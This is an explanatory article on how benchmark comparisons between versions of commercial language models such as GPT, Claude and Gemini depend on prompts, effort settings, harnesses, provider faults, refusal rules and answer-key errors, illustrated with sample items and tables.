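# Comparing Versions of Commercial Language Models on Reasoning Classification Benchmarks

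## What is compared when a new model version is tested

An AI benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, used to measure what a model can do. Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it, and the best-known commercial families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each company releases new versions several times a year. The usual evidence that a new version improves on the last one is a higher benchmark score, though the difference is often only a few points.

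Reasoning classification benchmarks are one kind of test used to support such claims. Each question, or item, takes several steps of thought, and the answer must come from a short, fixed list of labels, such as the letters A to D or "valid" and "invalid". (In machine learning, classification means sorting things under labels chosen beforehand.) The answer key lists the label that the benchmark counts as correct for each item.

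### Three forms of item

Most people know the four-option form from school exams.

> A sealed, rigid flask holds 2 moles of hydrogen and 1 mole of oxygen at 450 K and a pressure of 3 atmospheres. A spark turns all of it into water vapor, and the flask cools back to 450 K. What is the pressure now? (A) 1 atmosphere (B) 2 atmospheres (C) 3 atmospheres (D) 6 atmospheres

The correct label is B. Two moles of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two of water, so three moles of gas become two. At fixed volume and temperature, the pressure falls in the same proportion. Someone who knows the reaction but forgets to count the moles will pick C.

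GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark that appears in many release announcements, has 198 items of this form. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions of the full GPQA. The Diamond subset keeps those that both expert reviewers got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong even with free use of the web.

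*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends the same format to as many as ten options. It has 12,032 items in 14 subjects, including physics and law. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options, which human experts then checked. There is some evidence that the items call for reasoning, as GPT-4o scored 19 points higher when it wrote out its steps before answering, whereas doing so tended to hurt scores on the older MMLU benchmark. But "reasoning" is a loose description, because many errors come from gaps in knowledge. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning and 35% to missing knowledge of the subject.

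A syllogism needs no outside knowledge at all.

> Every violinist in the orchestra reads music. Some people who read music are left-handed. Therefore, some violinist in the orchestra is left-handed. Is this argument valid or invalid?

Formal Fallacies is a benchmark task with 250 items and two labels, valid and invalid. Each item asks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so an argument can be invalid even if its conclusion is true. For example, if everyone in an orchestra reads music and some people who read music are left-handed, it doesn't follow that someone in the orchestra is left-handed, because the left-handed people who read music may all be outside it. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023) reproduces a typical item, which is valid: all of Mildred's schoolmates are daughters of Jeanette, no daughter of Jeanette is a cousin of Cristi, and so no schoolmate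 of Mildred is a cousin of Cristi. The task belongs to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks chosen from those on which no model of the time beat the average human rater (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

In the remaining form, the solver reads a passage and judges a conclusion against it.

> The museum opens every day except Monday. Whenever it is open, either Ana or Ben staffs the ticket desk, and never both on the same day. Ben staffed the desk on Saturday.

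The passage entails "Somebody staffed the desk on Tuesday" and contradicts "Ana staffed the desk on Saturday". It leaves "Ana staffed the desk on Sunday" undetermined, since Ben may have staffed it that day. Each item pairs the passage with one such conclusion, and the solver has to decide whether the passage entails it, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.

Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) built *FOLIO*, a benchmark of 1,430 conclusions that follow this pattern, each labelled True, False or Unknown. They also wrote every sentence in formal logic so that a program could check the labels. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026), which calls the third label Uncertain and forbids the model to use anything from outside the passage.

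### Fixed labels and open answers

The question about the flask could instead have been open-ended, such as what happens to the pressure and why. Good answers could then differ widely in length and wording. With fixed labels, a few lines of code can mark every model's answers by the same standard. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for BIG-Bench Hard's success, because a few simple rules were enough to check any response.

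In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union describe the usual way to judge open answers. Experts write a rubric, another language model often applies it, and the evaluators should then compare a sample of the model's marks with human marks. The institutes also warn that automatic scoring leads evaluators to test abilities that a machine can easily mark rather than the ones they care about.

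Another drawback of labels is that a tester can't see from a correct letter how the model reached it. In one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model has to name the shape that a string of drawing commands produces. Kazemi and colleagues found that whenever the string had three line commands, the answer was "triangle". A model could learn that rule and score well without understanding geometry.

### From item to score

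A harness is the software that sends items to a model, extracts its answers and scores them. For the flask item, the harness builds a prompt, the full text that the model receives, from the question, the four options and an instruction on how to reply. The model replies, perhaps with several hundred words of chemistry. The harness then searches the reply for a phrase that states the chosen letter, compares that letter with the answer key, and records a one if they match or a zero if they don't.

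Test harnesses find a model's answer by simple pattern matching. Vals AI, an independent testing company, asks each model on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard to reason step by step and finish with "The correct answer is", followed by the letter in parentheses. Its harness looks for that wording and a few close variants. The MMLU-Pro harness tries two patterns and, if neither finds a letter, picks one of the options at random, so a model that reaches the right option but words its last line oddly may be scored on a random guess. Kearns describes a public leaderboard of freely downloadable models that avoids this search. Its harness takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability, so it always gets an answer. Testers of commercial models mostly have only the output text, so they usually have to search it.

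Accuracy is what comes out at the end:

accuracy = items answered with the label in the answer key ÷ all items in the benchmark

NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular items in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which the benchmark score can be used to estimate. People who quote a benchmark score usually have the wider population in mind, and the estimate is less certain than the score itself.

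Published accuracies may also average several runs. GPT-5.6 Sol has 95.20% on the Vals AI leaderboard, which is 188.5 of 198 items. Vals AI tests with two prompts, one with five worked examples and one without, and the half item presumably comes from averaging the two scores.

A version is one release in a model family, so GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 are two versions of GPT. The version name doesn't fully specify what a tester runs, because the same version works under different settings and may exist in several dated copies, called snapshots. Scores also depend on the harness, the code that runs the test. GPT-5.1 scored 86.62% at Vals AI but only 65.2% on the *GPQA* test in Inspect Evals, a public collection of test code from the UK government, though both used the 198 Diamond items. The sample prompt in Inspect Evals requires an answer of only the letter, which might explain some of the gap, but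 the code also has a step-by-step option that is on by default. The 21-point gap is far larger than the gain most new versions make over their predecessors.

### Who publishes the comparisons

Developers usually publish the first comparisons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its announcement included a table comparing them with other leading models. OpenAI's September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra also included rivals, and the rows that the software company Vellum copied from it compare Astra with several Claude models. Nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced the figures at release (TNW, 2026). A developer controls nearly everything about such a table, including the benchmarks, settings, rivals and publication date. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025), which examined 52 benchmarks reported by the three big companies, found that the choice of benchmarks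 changes from one release to the next.

The research group Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores that developers published for eight models, one per developer, with scores from its own runs. The published score for GPT-5 was 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The corresponding scores were 74.9% and 73.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, and 86.4% and 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. This is reassuring about large exaggerations, but small ones remain possible because the published score was higher in six of the eight cases and Epoch AI's own scores carried an uncertainty of two or three points. An overstatement of a point or two would have gone undetected, and many gains between versions are no bigger than that.

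Independent testers such as Vals AI and Epoch AI choose the items, prompts, settings and scoring rules, and they can apply the same ones to every company's models. Epoch AI also stores the prompt, response and score for each question, so an outsider can trace an item from prompt to score. These testers cannot control the model, which they access through the developer's service like any other customer.

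Claude Fable 5's safeguards made it refuse many science questions, and Vals AI ran it with an optional fallback that passed the refused items to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the score drops to 55.56% if refusals count as failures. The first figure measures what a customer with the fallback switched on would get, and the second measures what Fable 5 answers correctly by itself.

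Academics also compare models. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs to study the models' reliability. But academics probably have more influence through the benchmarks they write, because the choice of questions can affect how large the gap between versions looks. For example, Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o one point ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU and nine points ahead on MMLU-Pro.

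Government institutes publish scores too, as well as test code and guidance on method. They can also keep test items secret, which is hard for anyone who relies on public benchmarks. In July 2026 the US agency NIST announced a program to test models on data that developers never see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside researchers can contribute the data, and NIST supplies the measures and the scoring.

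### Two versions on 500 items

An invented example makes it easier to see what a published gain contains. A benchmark has 500 four-option items. The old version of a model answers 430 of them correctly, an accuracy of 86%, and the new version answers 440 correctly, an accuracy of 88%. An announcement would normally give those two percentages and stop. A tester who has kept the result for every item can also say which version was right where:

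| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version correct** | 410 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 40 |

Both versions are right on 410 items and both are wrong on 40. Only the new version is right on 30 items, and only the old version is right on 20. Readers can't work out these four counts from the two versions' accuracy percentages, which would be unchanged if the new version had kept all 430 of the old version's correct answers and added 10.

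Whether a rise from 86% to 88% means the new version is better depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

Both versions have to be tested on the same 500 items. A change of prompt, settings or scoring rule between the two runs could raise the score by two points without any improvement in the model.

The gain may be due to chance. A language model may answer the same item differently on a second try, and a different set of 500 similar items would have produced somewhat different totals.

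A real gain may not matter to a given user. It may come from questions the user would never ask, while the 20 items that only the old version got right may be the kind the user depends on.

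## Running the same test on two versions

Sending the same 500 items to two versions isn't enough to make the test the same. The tester also chooses a model name, a prompt, a reasoning effort, a set of tools and a limit on reply length, and needs rules for reading replies and handling missing ones.

### The model name

A harness sends a model name with every request. Some names include a date, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, and refer to a snapshot that is supposed to stay fixed. The developer can switch an undated name to a newer model, so a harness that ran in March could run again in June and test a different model without any sign of the change.

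Published papers don't always identify model versions precisely. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) lists the nine models tested. It gives a full dated name for GPT-4o mini but only "gemini-2.5-flash" for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it lists GPT-5.2 as "gpt-5" with a snapshot date of December 11, 2025. Some tables label that model GPT-5.2 and others GPT-5, the name of an earlier version. Anyone repeating the test would have to infer from the date that the model was GPT-5.2.

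Vendors also withdraw old versions. Chan noted in the July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that outsiders could not run code-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model. Once a version is withdrawn, testers can compare newer models only with its published scores, which came from someone else's test harness.

Chan's main example is the launch of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024. Anthropic's announcement reported MMLU scores of 86.8% for Opus and 86.4% for GPT-4, but the GPT-4 score dated from March 2023, and OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. The table's "GPT-4" label was accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean the newer version.

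A snapshot also fixes only the model, but many people use models through a product that adds its own instructions and settings. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about its quality. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company traced the problems to three changes in the product, one of which altered reasoning effort. The model and the API, the interface through which programs call it, did not change. A test run through Claude Code could therefore have found a decline that a test through the API would have missed.

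### The prompt

For *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) wrote 1,800 yes-or-no items about people standing in a line. Each item lists the neighboring pairs in shuffled order ("James is in front of Andrew", "Joseph is in front of James"), and the model must then judge whether one person is in front of another. The lines have between 4 and 1,024 people.

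They then replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". The logic of every item stayed the same, but the accuracies didn't:

| | In front of / behind | Left / right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 86.2% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4.1 by one point with the first wording and by nine and a half with the second. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, goes from last of the three to first. GPT-4.1's score fell partly because it favored one label, answering "yes" to 78% of the left/right items when "yes" was correct for only half. There is no reason to prefer either wording, so the gain a tester reported would depend heavily on which one they happened to pick.

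The instructions around an item can also change the result. Guo and colleagues tried seven ways of prompting on five text classification datasets, running every combination of model, dataset and prompt five times. In one dataset, AG News, the task is to choose a news story's topic from a list of four. When the prompt asked for the label straight away, GPT-5.2 scored 87.8% and GPT-4o mini 83.1%. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", GPT-4o mini rose to 86.9% and GPT-5.2 fell to 86.5%. Both models had the same prompt each time, but the added instruction eliminated the newer, larger model's 4.7-point lead.

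### Reasoning effort

Most recent commercial models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much they write. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, ran GPT-5.2 at five effort levels on 300 logic puzzles, including Sudoku and 19 other kinds. Unlike a classification item, each puzzle requires the model to return the full list of moves that solves it, so a lucky guess is close to impossible.

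GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of the puzzles (one puzzle) with reasoning switched off, 2.3% at low effort, 9.3% at medium, 20.7% at high and 27.0% at the highest setting. Waugh also ran two earlier versions at medium effort, where GPT-5 solved 6.0% and GPT-5.1 solved 7.7%. Going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 therefore added about three points, while raising GPT-5.2 from medium to high effort added about eleven. Waugh ran each test once and gives no margins of error, so the differences between versions could be chance, but the effect of effort is much too large to be explained that way.

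In a similar study with yes-or-no items, Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4 at four effort levels on 1,800 matched pairs. Each pair contains an item about a line of people and a reworded copy with the same correct answer. The copy turns some statements round ("Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the order again. The pairs test whether rewording changes a model's answer. The last column gives the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces.

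| Effort | Accuracy, original items | Accuracy, reworded items | Same answer to both | Average reasoning tokens, original items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 1,014 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 1,641 |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2,052 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first step. GPT-5 scored 94.1% on what appear to be the same original items at its minimal setting, where it produced no reasoning tokens. GPT-5.4 scores 17 points lower than that when it also answers without reasoning, but almost four points higher at low effort. A company could report either comparison using accurate numbers.

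Even at high effort, GPT-5.4 answered only 65.0% of the reworded items correctly when the line had 2,048 people, compared with 94.0% of the original items. Jiang and Zhai reworded the items differently at that length, so the length of the line may not be the only cause of the low score. The items also allow a shortcut, because the question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line and a single statement about either of them is enough to answer it. The study is therefore better evidence about how consistently a model applies a simple rule than about how many steps it can chain together.

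More reasoning does not always help with classification. Guo and colleagues found that asking large models to think step by step typically added one to three points. A more elaborate method called tree of thoughts, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning, cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on AG News from 83.1% to 49.2%. Reasoning helped more with irony and sarcasm. GPT-5.2's accuracy at spotting sarcastic tweets rose from 82.8% with a direct answer to 87.4% with the best reasoning method. Sorting news by topic takes little multi-step thought, which may be why these results differ so much from the puzzle results. Guo and colleagues also varied the prompt rather than the effort setting, and the two may have different effects.

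Effort labels also complicate comparisons between versions of the same model family, because a developer may change how much reasoning "medium" produces from one version to the next. If the new version writes twice as much at medium effort, testing both versions at medium doesn't compare them at equal effort. A tester can detect this by recording how many tokens each version uses.

### Tools and token limits

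A tool is something the model can use while it works, such as a calculator, a program that runs code or web search. Web search is a particular problem with public benchmarks because the answers may be online. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists searching for benchmark answers among the ways a model can score well without solving the task, and recommends disabling internet access unless the test needs it.

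Even legitimate tools can reverse a ranking. Waugh gave models tools for making moves on a puzzle and checking the board for broken rules. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort went from 20.2% without the tools to 56.0% with them, while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking went from 28.6% to 33.3%. Claude therefore led by about eight points without the tools but trailed by about 23 with them. Technical errors ended between 28% and 50% of the runs with tools, depending on the model and the set of puzzles, and may account for part of the gap.

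The token limit is the maximum length of a reply, usually including the reasoning. If a model reaches the limit before it states a label, the harness has no answer to score. Jiang and Zhai ran Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on and a limit of 24,000 tokens. On the original items, 100.0% of finished replies were correct, but accuracy was 87.0% when unfinished replies were counted as wrong. The 100.0% figure is closer to what the model can work out, while 87.0% is the accuracy a user with that limit would get.

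A token limit from an older test can make a better model look worse, because newer versions often reason at greater length. Guo and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per reply for most of their prompts and 2,048 for the longest kind, which may be enough to name the topic of a news story. In Jiang and Zhai's study, GPT-5.4 at high effort used an average of 2,052 tokens on reasoning alone. Its limit was 32,768, which it never reached. Whatever the limit, it's worth reporting how many replies from each version reached it.

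### Faults at the provider

The harness sends the items to servers run by the developer or by another company that hosts the model. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

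According to Anthropic's notice, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a greater effect from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic had already reported a fault that affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The share of affected requests peaked at 16%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some users had suspected a deliberate cut in quality, but in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic*, the company said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

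A bug of this size could easily hide the two-point gain in the 500-item example. Suppose the new version's normal accuracy is 88%, and a fault affects 16% of requests and lowers accuracy on those to 60%. The measured score is then 0.84 × 88 + 0.16 × 60, or about 83.5%, so the new version seems worse than the old one, which scored 86%. A fault that affects only 1% of requests can lower the score by less than one point, even if it makes every affected reply wrong.

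Outsiders have few good ways to check which model is answering, or whether it's working properly. API replies usually include a model name, which is worth storing because it can show that an undated name has moved to a new snapshot. But the name is only the provider's label, and it wouldn't have exposed the bugs of August 2025.

The international network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and looking into any substantial discrepancy. It recommends using the exploratory items for this, but there may be only two to five of them. With five items, testers might notice a badly broken model, but they couldn't detect a four-point drop. The network also points out that the same model may have different abilities depending on which company serves it, for example because one company stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing power. Testers should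 therefore record the provider as well as the model.

A stronger check is to rerun a few hundred fixed items on the old version when testing the new one. If the old version's score has changed a lot, something other than the version has changed. Small changes mean little, because a model's answers vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong. It also helps to repeat the test on another day and to alternate requests between the two versions, so that a temporary service problem affects both. Alternating doesn't protect against a fault that affects only one model, and Anthropic's bugs didn't affect all its models equally.

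### Unreadable replies, refusals and failed requests

A harness that searches for "The correct answer is (B)" may miss a reply that ends "So it has to be B." Suppose the new version phrases 3% of its replies that way and is right each time. It then loses credit for 15 of the 500 items, which is more than its ten-item gain. The old version may lose none, because somebody wrote the search pattern while looking at its replies. A tester who has kept the replies can easily fix this by rescoring both versions with a better pattern, without sending either model another request.

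Reading the replies marked wrong is the surest way to find such errors. The international network recommends checking them especially for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. Jiang and Zhai avoided most of the problem by asking for only "yes" or "no", which left fewer than 1% of replies unreadable for almost every model. But a model limited to a one-word reply can't write out its steps, unless it can reason separately before it replies.

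Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) maintain Inspect Evals, whose contributors check that their code reproduces the original results to within 5%. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, they report that larger mismatches are fairly common because the original researchers often didn't publish settings such as the exact service they called or the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word.

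Testers also need a consistent rule for handling refusals, because the choice of rule changed Claude Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score by almost 38 points. They should count the refusals for each version and state whether the developer's safeguards were on. Otherwise, a new version with stricter safeguards may appear to be worse at chemistry.

At GPT-5.2's highest effort setting, 35% of Waugh's requests failed before any response arrived. Every failure came between one and four hours after the request, and most came between two and three, so Waugh suspects a time limit on the server. The 27.0% success rate (81 of 300 puzzles) counts these failures as unsolved. Excluding them gives 81 of about 195, or 41.5%. If every failed request had produced a correct solution, the rate would have been 62%.

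Given enough time, the model would probably solve between 27% and 41.5% of these puzzles. The higher figure leaves out the puzzles that timed out, which are likely to be the harder ones, so it probably overstates the model's ability. The lower figure counts timeouts as wrong answers, even though they result from a limit on the service. It's still the right figure for a customer who needs an answer and would face the same limit.

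Retries can bias the comparison. Resending a request after a dropped connection is harmless, but resending one after a three-hour timeout gives the model a second attempt at an item that is probably hard. The same retry rule should apply to both versions, and the number of failures should appear next to each score.

### Identical settings or the best settings

A tester can use the same prompt, effort and limits for both versions, or look for the settings at which each performs best. The second approach is called elicitation.

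Official guidance on the choice is recent. NIST announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guide is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff who run these tests. The international network built on the draft in its July 2026 guidance and took three aims for a test from it: comparable results, conditions that resemble real use, and an affordable cost. These aims can conflict. For example, fixed settings keep costs low and make results easy to compare, but real users often adjust their prompts when they change models.

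According to the network, testers should always score every model's replies by the same rules. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings for every model depends on what they want to find out.

Identical settings make a test easy to repeat and give the tester few chances to favor one version. Companies also commonly want to know what to expect if they replace the model behind a working prompt and change nothing else, and they can find out by testing the new model with that prompt. Abbas and colleagues chose untuned prompts for every model in Inspect Evals, partly because there are far too many possible adjustments to try them all. They acknowledge that a shared prompt can still suit some models better than others, as happened with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 on AG News.

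The argument for elicitation is that a shared prompt may have been shaped around the old version, in which case the test partly measures how closely the new version resembles the old one. Results from a poor prompt are also a weak guide to what a model could do with a good one, which matters when checking whether a new version has acquired a dangerous ability.

But elicitation makes the result depend partly on the tester's effort. Someone who spends a week improving the prompt for the new version and an hour on the old one will find a gain that comes partly from the extra work. The risk is greatest in the results tables that developers publish at launch, because developers know their newest model best and want it to score well. A fair comparison would give each version the same number of trial prompts or hours of work, and would publish the settings the tester tried and dropped.

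Tuning can also fit a prompt to the quirks of particular items. The network therefore tells testers to tune on one set of items and report results on another, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70–80% of the benchmark for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 of the 198 items for the final result, too few to detect a two-point gain, since a single item would be worth about two points. A tester might do better to tune on the 250 questions of the full GPQA that aren't in Diamond and keep all 198 for the final run.

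A test with identical settings can show that the new version answers more items correctly with a given prompt and effort level, while a test with equal elicitation can show that the best result found for the new version beats the best found for the old one. A general claim that the new version is "better at reasoning" is more believable if it scores higher in both tests.

A launch table that gives only one model the favorable settings does not reliably show how much better that model is than its competitors or its own earlier version. For example, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU. Chan found that GPT-4o had been prompted to reason step by step, while the other models in the comparison had not. With the same method as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. This reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus, which scored 86.8%, from 1.9 points to 0.4, and its gain over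 GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 86.5%, from 2.2 points to 0.7. The caption said that GPT-4o had used step-by-step prompting, but a reader could easily have missed that the other models hadn't.

### Comparison at equal cost

Developers charge by the token, so a model that reasons for longer costs more to run. A new version may score higher partly because it reasons for longer, which makes each answer more expensive. To check for this, testers run both versions at several effort levels and record the accuracy and total cost at each. They can then compare the versions' accuracy at the same cost, or their cost at the same accuracy.

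Suppose the 500-item comparison used medium effort for both versions, and the tester also runs the old version at high effort. The costs here are invented.

| | Correct answers | Accuracy | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, medium effort | 430 | 86.0% | $10 |
| Old version, high effort | 442 | 88.4% | $25 |
| New version, medium effort | 440 | 88.0% | $25 |

At medium effort, the new version scores two points higher than the old one. At a cost of $25, however, the old version does at least as well. Customers could have gained the same two points before the new version came out by changing one setting.

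Differences in cost between real models can be much larger. In Waugh's tests with tools, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking each solved 26.7% of 30 puzzles. The average cost per attempt was $41.52 for GPT-5.2 Pro and $3.94 for Claude, a difference of about ten times that a table of scores would not show. The true costs were higher, because Waugh's records leave out some of the tokens used in runs that ended in errors.

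Guo and colleagues measured each method's efficiency by dividing its score by the number of tokens it used. The score was macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight however common it is. Many of the reasoning methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer but improved the score only slightly. Among the smaller models, answering directly was the most efficient method in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

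Such a ratio is easy to misread because a bad answer can score well by using few tokens. A model that replied "yes" to every one of Jiang and Zhai's items would be right half the time and use almost no tokens, so it would look far more efficient than GPT-5.4 at high effort. Guo and colleagues also report the gain in score per extra token, compared with direct answers. This number is negative both when a method lowers the score while using more tokens and when it raises the score while using fewer, so they print the change in score and the change in tokens beside it. Accuracy and token use are easier to read in separate columns.

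The choice of unit, money or tokens, also affects what an equal-cost comparison can show. Buyers care about money, but a developer can cut its prices at any time, and a new version may then score higher at equal cost without being any better at reasoning. Token counts don't depend on prices, but they are an imperfect measure of computing because a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and two versions may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

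## Answer keys, leaked questions and scores near the top

Even when both versions are tested under identical conditions, the test's questions and answers can distort the measured gain. The answer key may contain errors, or the new version's training data may have included the questions. And if both versions score close to 100%, they can differ on only a few questions.

### Errors in the answer key

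If the answer key has the wrong label for 15 of 500 items, a version that answers every question correctly scores 485, or 97%. To score higher, a version would have to give some of the same wrong labels.

Wrong labels can also put the worse version ahead, as in this invented example:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 485 items with a sound key | 470 | 465 |
| Correct answers to the 15 items with a wrong key | 15 | 7 |
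| Wrong answers that match the wrong key | 0 | 8 |
| **Published score** | 470 (94.0%) | 473 (94.6%) |
| **Questions really answered correctly** | 485 (97.0%) | 472 (94.4%) |

The old version answers 13 more questions correctly than the new version, but the new version is three ahead in the published scores. This is because the new version gets credit for eight wrong answers that match errors in the answer key, while the old version gets no credit for answering those eight questions correctly.

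Some real benchmarks have far more faulty items than this. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 items from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found faults in more than 9% of them. Adjusting for the subjects' different sizes gave an estimate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark. The faults included wrong labels, unclear questions, and items with no correct option or more than one. In one formal logic item, the answer key marks "(F and L) and not C" as correct and "F and L and not C" as wrong, though they mean the same thing.

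Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 items. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both scored 60% on all the virology items, but on the 43 sound ones they scored 86% and 93%. The faults may have hidden a real gain between versions, though the seven-point difference comes from only three answers.

Models usually did worse on faulty items than on sound ones. In formal logic and professional law, however, some models did as well or better on the faulty items, even though a good reasoner should often disagree with the answer key on them. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized these items during training.

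Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. In TabFact, where the model judges whether a statement about a table is true, they discarded 27 of 200 items and corrected the labels of three more. These faults caused about 75% of the models' errors on the original sample. The logic questions had far fewer faults because programs had generated them and computed the answers. Two of the three logic sets had no bad items and the third had nine in 200. These counts are minimums, since the method misses any faulty item on which every model agrees with the key.

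GPQA Diamond is harder to check because few people know enough to judge its questions. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of the items, or 16 of 198, may be invalid. Disagreement between models and the answer key can help find these items but doesn't show which answer is right. On two items, all seven model runs in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) chose the same option, which was wrong according to the key. A manual check of three suspicious items, including one of those two, found independent evidence of a wrong label for only one. Another item was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

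*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of how weak and strong language models answer each item to look for labels that may be wrong. It flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond items. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on an option marked wrong in the answer key. An incorrect key would produce that pattern, but so would a question with a persuasive wrong option, which GPQA's writers were trying to create.

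The answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions, may contain many errors. A team of chemists and biologists examined its text-only questions in their fields and found published evidence that directly conflicted with about 29% of the answers. Conflicting evidence doesn't always make an answer wrong, but an error rate even half that high would be far larger than most score gains from one model version to the next.

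A tester who finds errors in the answer key can correct them and rescore the saved answers. The tester should review every item on which either version was marked wrong, because checking only the new version's apparent errors will find corrections that favor the new version and miss those that favor the old one.

### One argument with two correct labels

Sometimes the right label depends on a convention.

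> All dragons are reptiles. All reptiles are animals. Therefore, some dragons are animals. Is this argument valid or invalid?

In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "all dragons are reptiles" implies that dragons exist, so the argument is valid. In modern logic, the same sentence means "if anything is a dragon, it is a reptile", which is true even if there are no dragons. The conclusion is true only if at least one dragon exists, so in modern logic it doesn't follow.

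Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested models on 9,600 syllogisms in English and Chinese. The items cover 24 forms of argument, all valid in traditional logic. Modern logic accepts 15 of the forms and rejects the other nine, which depend on the assumption that the things in question exist. The researchers scored the same replies by both keys. These are the results for the 2,400 English items whose subjects do exist:

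| | Accuracy, traditional key | Accuracy, modern key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| o3 | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100.0% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, accuracy falls by 31 points with one answer key and rises by 31 points with the other. Calculations from the two columns show that the change was in the nine disputed forms. GPT-4o accepted about 83% of the arguments in those forms, GPT-4.1 accepted 47%, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted none. All four models accepted more than 99% of the arguments in the 15 undisputed forms. The newer models had switched conventions, and the test provides almost no evidence that they had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

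The traditional column isn't a good measure of skill at traditional logic either. Every item is valid by that key, so a model can score 100% by always answering "valid". Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, did that on the English items. The prompt also told models to consider whether each term was an empty set, which raised most models' scores on the modern key.

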